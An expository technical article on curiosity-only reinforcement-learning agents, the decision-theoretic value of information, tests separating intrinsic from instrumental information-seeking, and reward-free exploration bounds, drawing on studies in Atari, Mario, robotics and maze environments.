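# Curiosity-only reinforcement-learning agents and tests separating intrinsic from instrumental information-seeking

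## Two reasons for seeking information

Information-seeking is behaviour by which an animal, a person or a machine finds something out. Suppose someone lifts the lid of a closed box and looks in. She may be about to choose between this box and another and want the better one, or she may have no choice to make and just want to know what is inside. An onlooker sees the same act in both cases. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, starts from these two possibilities: knowledge may be worth having for itself, and it also improves decisions.

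Information-seeking is instrumental when one seeks information because one expects it to improve later choices, and intrinsic when one seeks it for its own sake, whether or not it is useful. Psychologists make a similar distinction for motivation in general. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, quote the standard version from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, in which an intrinsically motivated person does something for its inherent satisfaction and not for a separable consequence. They also warn that this kind of definition can be circular. One can always redescribe the satisfaction as another consequence.

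Two bodies of research try to isolate the second motive. In machine learning, researchers build agents whose only training reward is for surprise, novelty or learning, and have run them in 54 games and simulated environments. In psychology, neuroscience and economics, experimenters offer animals and people information that cannot affect any decision and make them give something up to get it. For instance, they sell people early news of a lottery result that the buyer can do nothing about. The training work is based on a theory of reward, and the experiments on a theory of what information is worth.

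### Reward and learned value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning its situation so far as that matters for what happens next. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state together with a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy, and learning consists in changing that rule. The target is the return, the total of all rewards from now on, often with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the undiscounted version like this:

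V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, R is the reward function, and E is the average over all random outcomes while the agent follows its policy. V is the value of the starting state under that policy. The agent does not know V at the outset and has to estimate it from experience. This estimate is called the learned value.

A state can give no reward and still have high value because it usually leads to states that give high reward, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains when it introduces the two terms. Lifting a lid, for example, gives no reward, but if better choices tend to follow, the learned value of lifting rises and the agent lifts lids. An agent can therefore learn to seek information avidly even though it is never rewarded for information itself.

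The reward in that story is extrinsic, meaning that the training signal, such as money or a game score, is tied to a task set from outside. An intrinsic reward is a training signal computed from the agent's own experience or predictions, with no reference to a task. Surprise is the usual example. A curiosity-only agent is trained entirely on intrinsic reward. Both kinds of reward work with the same learning algorithm, which receives a number and runs the same way whatever produced it. Barto (2012) starts from this point in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Jürgen Schmidhuber had made the same observation in 1991 about artificial curiosity, which needed no separate system in his design.

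### What a look is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. Decision theorists usually trace the idea to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. In symbols, with u for utility and a for the action:

Value of information = E[ max over a of E(u | a, signal) ] − max over a of E(u | a)

The left-hand term is the value of the agent's best action given what the signal reveals, averaged over everything it might reveal. The right-hand term is the highest expected value the agent can get from a single action chosen without seeing the signal.

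Suppose the right box holds $4, and the agent knows it. The left box holds either $10 or nothing, at even odds. Without looking, the agent should take the left box, which is worth $5 on average. If it can look in the left box first, it finds $10 half the time and takes it. The other half of the time it finds nothing and takes the $4 on the right, so it averages $7. Looking first adds $2 on average, so an agent that cares only about money should pay up to $2 to look.

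If the only change is that the left box now holds either $10 or $6, lifting the lid still reveals which of two equally likely amounts is inside, and the amounts still differ by $4. But the left box now holds more than the right one in either case. The agent averages $8 whether or not it looks, so looking is worth nothing.

| Left box | Right box | Average, choosing blind | Average after a free look | Value of the look | Average after a $1 look |
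|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 or $0 | $4 | $5 | $7 | $2 | $6 |
| $10 or $6 | $4 | $8 | $8 | $0 | $7 |

In the $10-or-$6 game, the contents of the left box are decision-irrelevant information, meaning that learning them cannot change which action is best, now or later. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this idea precisely. An observation is "material" if removing it lowers the best expected utility the decision-maker can reach. One example is a model that predicts applicants' university grades. In the example, an applicant's high school affects the quality of their education, so knowing it improves the prediction. Gender has no bearing on the grade, so the model predicts just as well without it.

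The words "or later" matter because a fact that is useless now may inform a later decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) handles this by removing useless observations from a diagram of the decision problem one at a time, since removing one can reveal that another is useless too.

Information can change an agent's beliefs and still be worthless. In the earlier game with $10 or nothing on the left, if the agent gets a tip instead of a look, a tip that is right 80% of the time is worth $1. A tip that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even when it indicates that the left box is empty, the chance of $10 is still 45%. The box is then worth $4.50 on average, and the agent takes it anyway.

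### Why free information cannot hurt an ideal chooser

The free look didn't make the agent worse off in either game. This holds in general, and the best-known proof is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the note as a reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer to bet on a probability that rests on more evidence, if a probability that rests on less is equally correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected utility at least as high, provided the evidence is free. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this argument in the 1920s but left it unpublished. Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

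For each possible finding k and each action a, let g(k, a) be the probability of k times the expected utility of action a given k. An agent that acts without looking must choose one action for all findings, so the highest expected utility it can get is the maximum over a of the sum of g(k, a) over k. An agent that looks first can choose an action for each finding separately, so it can get the sum over k of the maximum of g(k, a) over a. The second value cannot be smaller than the first, because the agent that looks can ignore the finding and take the action it would have chosen without looking. The two values are equal only when a single action is among the best for every possible finding.

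In *The Value and Cost of Information*, Tamuz (2026) shows when a signal has value by plotting the best attainable utility against the agent's belief. With $10 or nothing on the left, let q be the probability that the box is full. The best attainable utility is the larger of 10q and 4, so the line is flat until q reaches 0.4 and then rises. Before looking, the agent's belief is 0.5. Looking moves it to 0 or 1, which average to 0.5. Because the line bends between 0 and 1, the average of the utilities at those two points is higher than the utility at 0.5, and the difference is the value of looking. The 55% tip moves the belief only to 0.45 or 0.55. Both points lie on the straight stretch above the bend, so the tip has no value. With $10 or $6 on the left, the whole line is straight, so no signal about that box has value, however accurate it is.

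David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) had dealt with a wider question, how to rank two sources of information. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it makes available every result that the other does. Blackwell's theorem, in the form Tamuz gives, is that this happens exactly when the less informative source is a garbling of the more informative one, meaning that someone with the more informative signal could produce the other by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the world. The 55% tip, for example, could be produced by lifting the lid and then misreporting the contents 45% of the time. Total silence is a garbling of every source, so the claim that free information cannot hurt is a special case of the theorem.

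All this is about a lone and ideal decision-maker, and the qualifications are not idle. Skyrms goes through several:

- Looking must not alter what one looks at. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- The agent must be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then act on them. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who learns the right lesson from the evidence and goes on to pick the worst act available.

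The restriction to a lone agent matters because others may respond to an agent's seeking information. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a predictor who has stocked two boxes according to whether she expects the agent to check the weather first. Under causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they cause, an agent who checks can expect 50 cents, compared with a dollar for one who doesn't.

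Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure in *Don't Look Now*. The agent glances at an unmarked clock whose hand has 60 possible positions, and the glance narrows these to three neighbouring ones. If the true position is odd, two of the three candidates are even, so the agent buys a 60-cent bet on even and loses. If the true position is even, it bets on odd and loses. The agent cannot tell exactly what evidence it has received, and it can foresee before looking that the glance will mislead it. Ahmed and Salow accept that it is not obvious whether real perception works like this. An experimenter can largely avoid the problem by using a signal with a few outcomes that nobody could confuse.

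### Charging for information that cannot help

If the agent in the $10-or-$6 game pays $1 to look, it still takes the left box, as it would have without looking, and ends up with $9 instead of $10, or $5 instead of $6. It loses $1 in every possible case, not just on average, so an ideal agent that wants information only for its use will refuse to pay.

The costed-information test is an experiment that offers subjects information irrelevant to their decisions, but requires them to give up money, food or task reward, or to accept effort or pain, to get it. When such information is free, a purely instrumental agent is indifferent to it. Ahmed and Salow note that looking is still permissible for that agent, so a subject that looks for free reveals very little about its motive. If looking requires a sacrifice, a purely instrumental agent will decline. The most a subject will give up or endure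 for the information also measures how much it wants to know.

A payment shows only that at least one of three assumptions is false: that the subject wants information only for its use, that it has understood the set-up, and that it is choosing well. The subject may not believe that the information is useless, because knowing things has usually helped it before. It may pay out of habit. Or it may have a use for the answer that the experimenter overlooked, such as deciding what to buy on the way home.

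Knowing may also change what the outcomes are worth. In Schwarz's example, a reader who learns the villain's name before reading a crime novel will enjoy the book less, so the information does harm even though it is free. Conversely, some people cannot stand suspense and would pay to end it. We can't tell from the payment alone whether they want to know for its own sake or want relief from the suspense.

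Refusals are weaker evidence still. A subject that declines to pay $1 may value the knowledge at 90 cents.

### Three things "intrinsic" can mean

Much of the confusion about curious machines comes from using the same word for the designer's purpose, the content of the reward signal and the trained agent's aims.

Designers mostly add a reward for surprise as a means to another goal. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the designer wants the agent to score, but the first points come only after a long and precise series of moves. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, cites an estimate that random play reaches them once in 500,000 attempts. An agent that is also rewarded for surprise along the way has a better chance of reaching them.

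What the signal measures is a separate question, which can be answered by reading the training code. A reward for prediction error refers to the agent's own predictions and not to any task, so it is intrinsic in the sense defined above even if the designer cares only about the score. Barto doubts that the line is sharp, at least in animals, because the brain generates every reward signal internally, including the one that follows a pat on the head, and objects in the outside world trigger curiosity just as they trigger appetite. Barto instead proposes a continuum from rewards closely tied to survival and reproduction, such as those for eating, to rewards whose connection to them is long and uncertain, such as those for play. But this continuum sorts rewards by what they are for, with natural selection in the designer's place. On Barto's account, curiosity has benefits but counts as intrinsic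 because they are remote.

The trained agent's motivational structure consists of the outcomes it pursues for themselves, the outcomes it pursues as means, and the actions it takes merely out of habit. Neither the purpose nor the code settles what that structure is. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, was rewarded only for winning, and Nagel uses it to show that an agent can gain a great deal of knowledge without curiosity. Learning can also turn means into something more like ends. Animals come to work for a signal that has often preceded food, an effect psychologists call secondary reinforcement, and Barto points out that learned value in machines plays a similar role.

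A change of circumstances can sometimes help tell these apart. Barto recounts a 1971 experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested them well fed, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could find out that the food was now less satisfying. A fixed habit would not have changed so quickly.

Suppose a trained agent pays $1 to lift the lid in the $10-or-$6 game. If its training reward was money alone, it may have learned to look in games where looking earned it more money, and carried the habit over to this one. If its training reward also included a bonus for surprise worth more than a dollar, lifting the lid loses money but increases the total reward that shaped its policy. It would still be unclear whether the agent is after the knowledge, the surprise, or just the lifting of lids.

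## Agents trained on a curiosity reward alone

If an agent has never received a task reward, its exploration cannot be a habit learned from earlier task rewards. Its behavior must come from the intrinsic reward, the learning algorithm and the environment.

Jürgen Schmidhuber dates the first agent with a curiosity reward to his own work in 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). A world model predicted what the agent would observe next, and a controller chose the actions and received reward in proportion to the model's errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains why this should produce exploration. The controller learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations and improves, the reward for them fades, and the controller gets "bored" and turns to something else. Schmidhuber also saw that anything inherently unpredictable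 would keep producing reward indefinitely, and proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

Schmidhuber's 1991 test world had only 100 states. In a video game, the model has to predict images, and most of what changes in an image may not matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict the position of every leaf, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels would stay curious about leaves indefinitely. They wanted the reward to cover only things that the agent controls or that can affect it, so they trained a neural network to infer from two successive frames which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with this, so the training doesn't push the network to include them in its internal summary of a frame. The agent's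 reward was the error in predicting these summaries.

Trained on this reward alone, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to kill or dodge enemies. It stopped at a pit because jumping it requires a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. In a maze built on the game *Doom*, it often reached the farthest rooms, more than 250 steps away by the best route, while an agent moving at random tended to get stuck against walls.

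Pathak and colleagues also saw something like Schmidhuber's boredom. The agent trained on level 1 of *Mario* covered a mean distance of 319 on level 3 with its policy frozen, but only 98 after further curiosity training on level 3. It had met an obstacle it couldn't pass, and once everything before the obstacle became predictable, it had almost no reward left to learn from and its policy slowly degenerated.

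### How the 54-environment study worked

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the same kind of reward in 54 environments. These were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong* with curious agents on both sides, two simulated robotics tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent receives the current screen x (in practice, the last four frames in greyscale), and its policy picks an action a.
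2. The game returns the next screen, x′. An embedding network, written φ, turns x′ into a list of 512 numbers called features.
3. A forward model, written f, predicts those 512 numbers from x and a alone.
4. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual features.

r = ‖ f(x, a) − φ(x′) ‖²

The reward for a move shrinks as the model learns to predict its result. Suppose there are only two features. If the model predicts (3, 1) and the next screen's features are (3, 3), the reward is 0² + 2² = 4. Once the model has seen this move a few times and predicts (3, 2.5), the same move earns 0.25. Training adjusts the forward model to reduce r and the policy to increase it, so the agent has to keep finding moves whose results the model can't yet predict well.

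Squared prediction error is a special case of surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to what happened. If the model's predictive distribution is normal, with mean f(x, a) and fixed standard deviation σ, then −log p equals ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so squared error and surprisal rank outcomes in the same order.

The choice of φ matters a lot because an agent can only be surprised by differences that show up in the features. Burda and colleagues wanted features that were compact, kept the important information and did not change during training. If the features change, the reward for a move changes too, even when the agent has learned nothing new about that move. None of the four kinds of features they tried was guaranteed to have all three properties.

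| Features | How φ treats a screen | Compact | Keeps what matters | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Leaves it as it is | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random | Passes it through a network with random, fixed weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | Uses a network trained to guess the action between two screens, as in Pathak and colleagues | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Variational autoencoder | Uses a network trained to compress the screen so that another network can rebuild it | Yes | Yes | No |

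Pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the prediction errors. The autoencoder was less stable than random or inverse-dynamics features and performed no better, so most of the results concern the latter two. The researchers were surprised that random features worked well and thought it suggested that these games are visually simpler than people had assumed. Trained features did better than random ones when the agent moved to new *Mario* levels.

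The researchers also hid the end of the game from the agent. Usually, when a game ends, the learning algorithm receives a signal that no more reward will follow. The curiosity reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so each extra step can only add to the total. An agent that gets this signal therefore has a reason to stay alive even if there is nothing interesting left to see. In some games this is enough to play well. Burda and colleagues point out that in *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent given a reward of +1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score. They therefore removed the signal. When an agent died, the game restarted, and the learning algorithm treated the opening screen as the next observation.

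### What the agents did

The researchers recorded the game score but did not use it for training. The curious agent scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. For most of training, these figures were somewhat lower, about 71% and 67%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agent's scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself.

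In *Mario*, the agent did much better when the researchers collected experience from 2,048 copies of the game at once instead of 128. It reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In the robotics tasks, a simulated ant with eight joints developed something like a walk, and an agent with one paddle learned to intercept and strike two balls. The two curiosity-driven *Pong* agents kept up longer and longer rallies, until the game emulator began cycling through background colours and stopped responding to the controls.

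Curious agents could also do worse than random play, for example in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, and in some games they looked as if they were trying to minimise the score. In ordinary *Pong*, against the built-in opponent, the games kept getting longer after the score had levelled off. Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent was maximising the number of bounces, not the points.

These results are eight years old. At the time, the open question was whether an agent with no task reward would learn anything recognisable at all. Since then, researchers have mostly studied which intrinsic rewards lead to which behaviours, and in which environments.

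### Why the score rises when nobody rewards it

In *Breakout*, each run of hits leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict. An agent rewarded for prediction errors therefore knocks out bricks and scores points as a by-product. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is typical of games made for people, because designers guide players by putting new things along the path to success, and an agent that looks for new things follows the same path.

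This explanation was made after the fact, but it implies that the match between curiosity and score should vary from game to game. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) reports relevant figures for agents trained for 100 million frames on each of three Atari games. One curiosity-only agent used the reward from Pathak and colleagues. Another used random network distillation, in which the reward is the error in predicting a fixed random network's output for the current screen. The table gives the average game reward per step.

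| Game | Random play | Reward from Pathak and colleagues only | Random network distillation only | Trained on game score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.216 | 0.0003 |

In *Breakout*, both curious agents scored higher than the agent trained on the score. In *Seaquest*, an underwater shooting game, they did about as well as random play, and the agent trained on the score did five times better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one curious agent scored nothing and the other did far better than the agent trained on the score. Each agent has only one figure per game, with no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences may be noise. The large differences fit the idea that curiosity matches the score only in particular games, and the *Montezuma's Revenge*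 result suggests that the match also depends on how the agent computes surprise.

Curiosity-only agents did less well in a more recent comparison. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and agents in *Crafter*, a game similar to *Minecraft* with a tree of achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. The adults and children played for up to 20 minutes without instructions or a visible score. The researchers trained two kinds of curiosity-only agent for a million steps, with 13 runs of each. Adults did better than these agents on every measure of exploration, and an agent trained on a reward tailored to the game's structure beat them on most. The designers of *Crafter* also laid out a path, through its achievements, but the curiosity-only agents did not get very far along it. The adults'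 lead is weak evidence of a better kind of curiosity, because they had a lifetime of experience to draw on. The agent with the tailored reward started with no such experience, so its lead suggests that the intrinsic rewards were at fault.

### Staying alive for the sake of surprise

Burda and colleagues found that their agents avoided dying even without a signal that death was the end. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that they could predict it well.

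Suppose an agent has reached a new part of a game, 300 steps from the start. Each step there earns 1 unit of surprise, at least for a while, and steps through the familiar part earn none. If the agent dies, it needs 300 steps to get back and misses the surprise it could have collected in that time. The agent therefore learns to place a higher value on staying alive, even though its reward has no term for survival or death.

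Even an agent with a single kind of reward has means and ends, at least as far as its training goes. Surprise is the end, and dodging an enemy or returning a ball is a means to it. Survival is also only a means, and death is, as Burda and colleagues put it, "just another transition" to such an agent. If every death dropped the agent into a newly generated world, dying could be the quickest way to find something surprising, and the same reward would favour it.

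*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) shows that an agent's survival can depend heavily on where it finds reward, even when survival itself isn't rewarded. The agents moved around a grid with lava, which ended the episode, and slippery ice, which made movement partly random. One agent was rewarded for information gain, the expected change in its model of the world. It discovered more of the grid than any other agent but often died, because it kept trying to learn about the ice and slid into the lava. Another was rewarded for empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next. It never died, because it stayed where it started, where its actions had predictable results, and explored almost nothing. An observer who saw only the death counts could mistake this behavior for a fear of death.

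Other evidence of self-preservation in curious agents is harder to interpret. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (2021), Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with prediction error as its only reward, and it spent roughly its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance. But an episode ended early if the robot was about to fall, so staying upright gave it more steps and therefore more reward, regardless of what happened in those steps. The *Mario* agent of 2017 may have had the same incentive. Pathak and colleagues thought it learned to avoid enemies because dying early kept it in a small, familiar part of the game. But Burda and colleagues note that earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected the effect of signaling the end of an episode.

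### Behaviours that come and go

If an agent seeks surprise for its own sake and everything else only as a means to it, a behaviour should fade once it stops producing surprise. Groth and colleagues tracked how behaviour changed over 100,000 episodes. They trained the humanoid and a simulated robot arm in a bin with two cubes, and described one run of each in detail.

The arm began by pushing both cubes around. At about 15,000 episodes it began to prefer the red cube and lift it, perhaps because height gave it a new way to cause prediction errors. By 25,000 it could lift a cube reliably. From about 40,000 it carried cubes over long distances at a lower height. At around 70,000 it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began moving both cubes at once. The humanoid learned to swing its arms to take larger steps, then to stand on one foot, then to catch itself when falling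 backwards and sit down. At around 55,000 episodes it returned to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps.

At 25,000 episodes the arm lifted red cubes, but it later switched to other behaviours while the reward formula stayed the same. The prediction model had changed, so the formula gave different rewards for the same movements. This switch is evidence that the arm was not built to lift red cubes, though someone who watched it only at 25,000 episodes could reasonably conclude that it was.

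The abandoned skills were still useful. Groth and colleagues saved copies of the policy during training and used them as skills for a new agent learning to lift the red cube. Copies saved between episodes 10,000 and 30,000 helped about as much as a series of hand-designed intermediate rewards.

### Which curiosity leads where

*Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, compared six candidate intrinsic rewards, including surprise, in simulated mazes of 100 states. Each mixed maze had four special rooms: one that was easy to enter by accident and hard to leave, one with exits to many distant places, one where actions had partly random results, and an ordinary one. The agents had to learn the maze as they explored it.

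| Reward | What earns it | Where the agent went |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Reaching states it has rarely visited | Almost evenly everywhere |
| Surprise | Transitions it thought unlikely | Increasingly to the random room |
| Information gain | Transitions that change its model a lot | Everywhere, then wandering at random once there was little left to learn |
| Empowerment | Reaching states where its actions have many predictable results | Mostly the room that is easy to fall into |
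| Maximum occupancy | Unlikely transitions and varied actions | Much as with surprise, but a little more random |
| Successor-predecessor | Reaching states that are hard to get to from elsewhere | Almost evenly everywhere, but it took longer |

The room that is easy to fall into works like a restart after death, a comparison Gruaz and colleagues also make. In mazes with such a room, agents seeking surprise or information gain fell into it often, because their rewards encouraged them to try every available action and many of these led there. Novelty-seekers avoided it because they had already been there so many times. Not every curious agent will therefore avoid the restart.

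One can therefore sometimes infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, but only in an environment where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. In plain mazes without special rooms, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new states at very similar rates. The reward signals themselves can also be hard to tell apart. When Gruaz and colleagues computed all six reward signals for an agent moving at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, although agents seeking one behaved quite differently from agents seeking the other.

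The agent's behavior also depends on what information it has about its environment. The empowerment-seeker stayed in the room that is easy to fall into because it treated unexplored places as offering little control. When the researchers gave it a correct map, it spent most of its time in the room with many exits. The reward was the same in both cases, but an observer who didn't know what information the agent had could easily have inferred two different motives.

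Two findings from 2025 further complicate the inference. Mantiuk and colleagues also trained an agent that learned its own internal description of what it saw, and rewarded it for novelty. The descriptions kept shifting slightly during training, so familiar scenes still counted as new, and the agent explored little. In the *Crafter* study, one agent's reward was based on entropy, which is high when an agent spreads its time over many different states. Lidayan and colleagues found that the states this agent visited had lower entropy than those visited by the other trained agents, including the one trained on the game's achievements. However, they grouped game situations by what the player was facing and carrying, while the agent's reward was computed differently, so the agent may have found plenty of variety that they did not count.

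### What a good score leaves open

Curiosity-only agents can score highly, so skilled play, even when it looks like an effort to win, does not show that the player was trained to win or cares about winning. In *Pong*, for example, an agent that seeks points and an agent that seeks long rallies both have to learn to return the ball, and they behave differently only when winning the point would end the rally.

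Curious agents' resemblance to human players is also weak evidence about why the agents explore. Matusch and colleagues compared this resemblance with three intrinsic measures of each agent's experience in their three Atari games and *Minecraft*. The variety of an agent's screens correlated at 0.89 with similarity to human players and only 0.54 with task reward. They measured similarity as the overlap between the sets of screens that the agent and the people encountered, after shrinking each screen to 8 by 8 pixels in four shades of grey. Two players can see the same screens for different reasons, and the researchers did not know what instructions the people had received.

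It is harder to tell whether a trained agent still seeks surprise when it acts. In the systems of Pathak and colleagues and Burda and colleagues, the forward model only computes the reward, and the policy does not use it to choose actions. Deleting the forward model after training would therefore not change how the agent plays. The *Mario* agent that covered a distance of 319 in level 3 had a frozen policy, so surprise could not change how it chose its actions. Its exploration looks more like a habit formed by surprise during training than a search for surprise.

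The maze agents of Gruaz and colleagues, by contrast, use their current model of the maze before each move to estimate how much intrinsic reward each action will lead to, so a change in what they expect can immediately change what they do. The experiment with the well-fed rats was meant to detect this difference. A similar test for a game-playing agent would be to make death lead somewhere unfamiliar and let the agent discover this without further training of its policy. An agent that avoids death as a means to surprise should then stop avoiding it, while one that avoids death out of habit should continue. Burda and colleagues did not run such a test, but the design of their agents suggests that they would keep avoiding death.

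These experiments also did not require the agent to give anything up to get information. In a game, seeing something new usually leads to more new things, so a curious agent has an instrumental reason to look as well as an intrinsic one. And since a curiosity-only agent receives no money, food or task reward, an experimenter cannot make it give up any of these in exchange for information.

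## Exploring first and receiving the task later

Suppose an agent can explore a building today, and tomorrow someone will ask it to fetch either a key or a lamp, with equal probability. The key is in one of two rooms and the lamp is in the other. Tomorrow the agent will have time to try only one room, and fetching the right object pays $10. An agent that hasn't explored picks the right room half the time and earns $5 on average, while one that has explored earns $10. Exploring today is therefore worth $5, even though the agent has no task yet and can't know which one it will get.

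Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, formulated this kind of situation as a mathematical problem with two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts in an unknown environment for a number of episodes and sees states but no rewards. In the planning phase, it can no longer act in the environment. It then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it has collected. It may have to do this for any number of reward functions, including ones designed by an adversary, as long as each gives rewards between 0 and 1 per step. A better exploration method needs fewer episodes for the agent to do this reliably.

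### Learning to reach every state

Jin and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a state s and a step h of the episode. Create a temporary reward of 1 for being in s at step h, and 0 for everything else.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on that reward for a fixed number of episodes, and keep every policy it tries. Change each policy so that it acts at random in state s at step h, since a later task may call for any action there.
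3. Do this for every state and every step, and put all the policies into one pool.
4. Draw policies from the pool at random, run them, and record what happens.
5. When a reward function arrives, use the records to estimate where each action leads from each state, and compute the best policy for that reward in the estimated environment.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent will never learn much about them. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ε the acceptable shortfall in total reward. The algorithm can ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it with probability below ε/(2SH²). There are at most SH combinations of state and step, and getting one wrong loses at most H in reward, so ignoring all these states reduces total reward by at most SH × H × ε/(2SH²) = ε/2.

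With enough data on the remaining states, the agent can estimate the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε, which is enough for planning. If ε is 0.1 and the best policy for some new reward is worth 5, the agent's estimate for that policy is at least 4.9. The agent would pick a different policy only if its estimate for that one were at least as high, so the policy it picks is worth at least 4.8.

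### The price of not knowing the task

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of exploration episodes is at most of the order of

H⁵S²A/ε² + S⁴AH⁷/ε

The first term is the number of episodes needed to record data in step 4, and the second is the number needed to learn to reach all the states. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can succeed with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² episodes.

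| Change | First term | Second term | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many steps per episode | ×32 | ×128 | ×4 |
| Twice as many states | ×4 | ×16 | ×4 |
| Half the permitted shortfall | ×4 | ×2 | ×4 |

The first term, usually the only one people quote, is larger than the second only when the shortfall ε is below roughly 1/(S²H²). With 10 states and 10 steps, that threshold is one ten-thousandth.

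If the agent knows the reward from the start, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states, S, rather than with S². At any given state, it only has to estimate one number per action, the average reward that follows. An agent that doesn't know the reward has to estimate the probability of every possible next state, because the reward may turn out to favour any of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, calls this extra data requirement the "price of reward generality". It finds that exploring once takes less data than learning each task separately when the number of tasks exceeds roughly the number of states.

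Later work reduced the dependence on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) dropped the separate practice runs for each state. Its agent always heads for the places where its estimates could be most wrong, and the amount of exploration it needs grows with H⁴. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to H³. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proved that no method can improve on H³ if the effects of actions may change from step to step. Doubling the length of an episode then requires eight times as much exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) gave a method that needs an amount of exploration growing only logarithmically with H if actions have the same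 effects at every step and the total reward per episode is at most 1.

The extra factor of S comes from preparing for every possible task, not from exploring without a reward. Ridel and Cohen also consider an agent that explores without seeing rewards but will later receive one from a limited class fixed in advance. For small ε, the exploration needed is of the order of H³SA/ε², the same as for learning a single task whose reward is visible from the start. In *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2026) let the agent know all M possible reward functions while it explores. The exploration needed is then about H³SA/ε² times log M, so going from a hundred possible tasks to ten thousand only doubles it.

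### Pretraining for tasks that come later

These guarantees are for environments small enough to list every state. According to the literature review in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), theory also covers linear models well, but results for deep learning are partial. Engineers use the approach anyway and call it unsupervised pretraining. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes the most ambitious version, the behavioural foundation model, an agent that trains on records without rewards and can then act well on many different reward functions without further learning or planning.

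The trick is to describe tasks by lists of numbers. The agent learns features φ(s) of each state, and approximates a reward function as a weighted sum of them:

R(s) ≈ φ(s) · z

If the features were forward speed and height, for example, z = (1, −0.5) would be the task of moving fast while staying low. Real features are learned and don't have such neat meanings. During pretraining, the agent practises on many randomly drawn values of z, which are made-up tasks much like the temporary rewards of Jin and colleagues. At test time, someone supplies a few states labelled with the real reward, linear regression finds the z that fits them best, and the agent follows its policy for that z.

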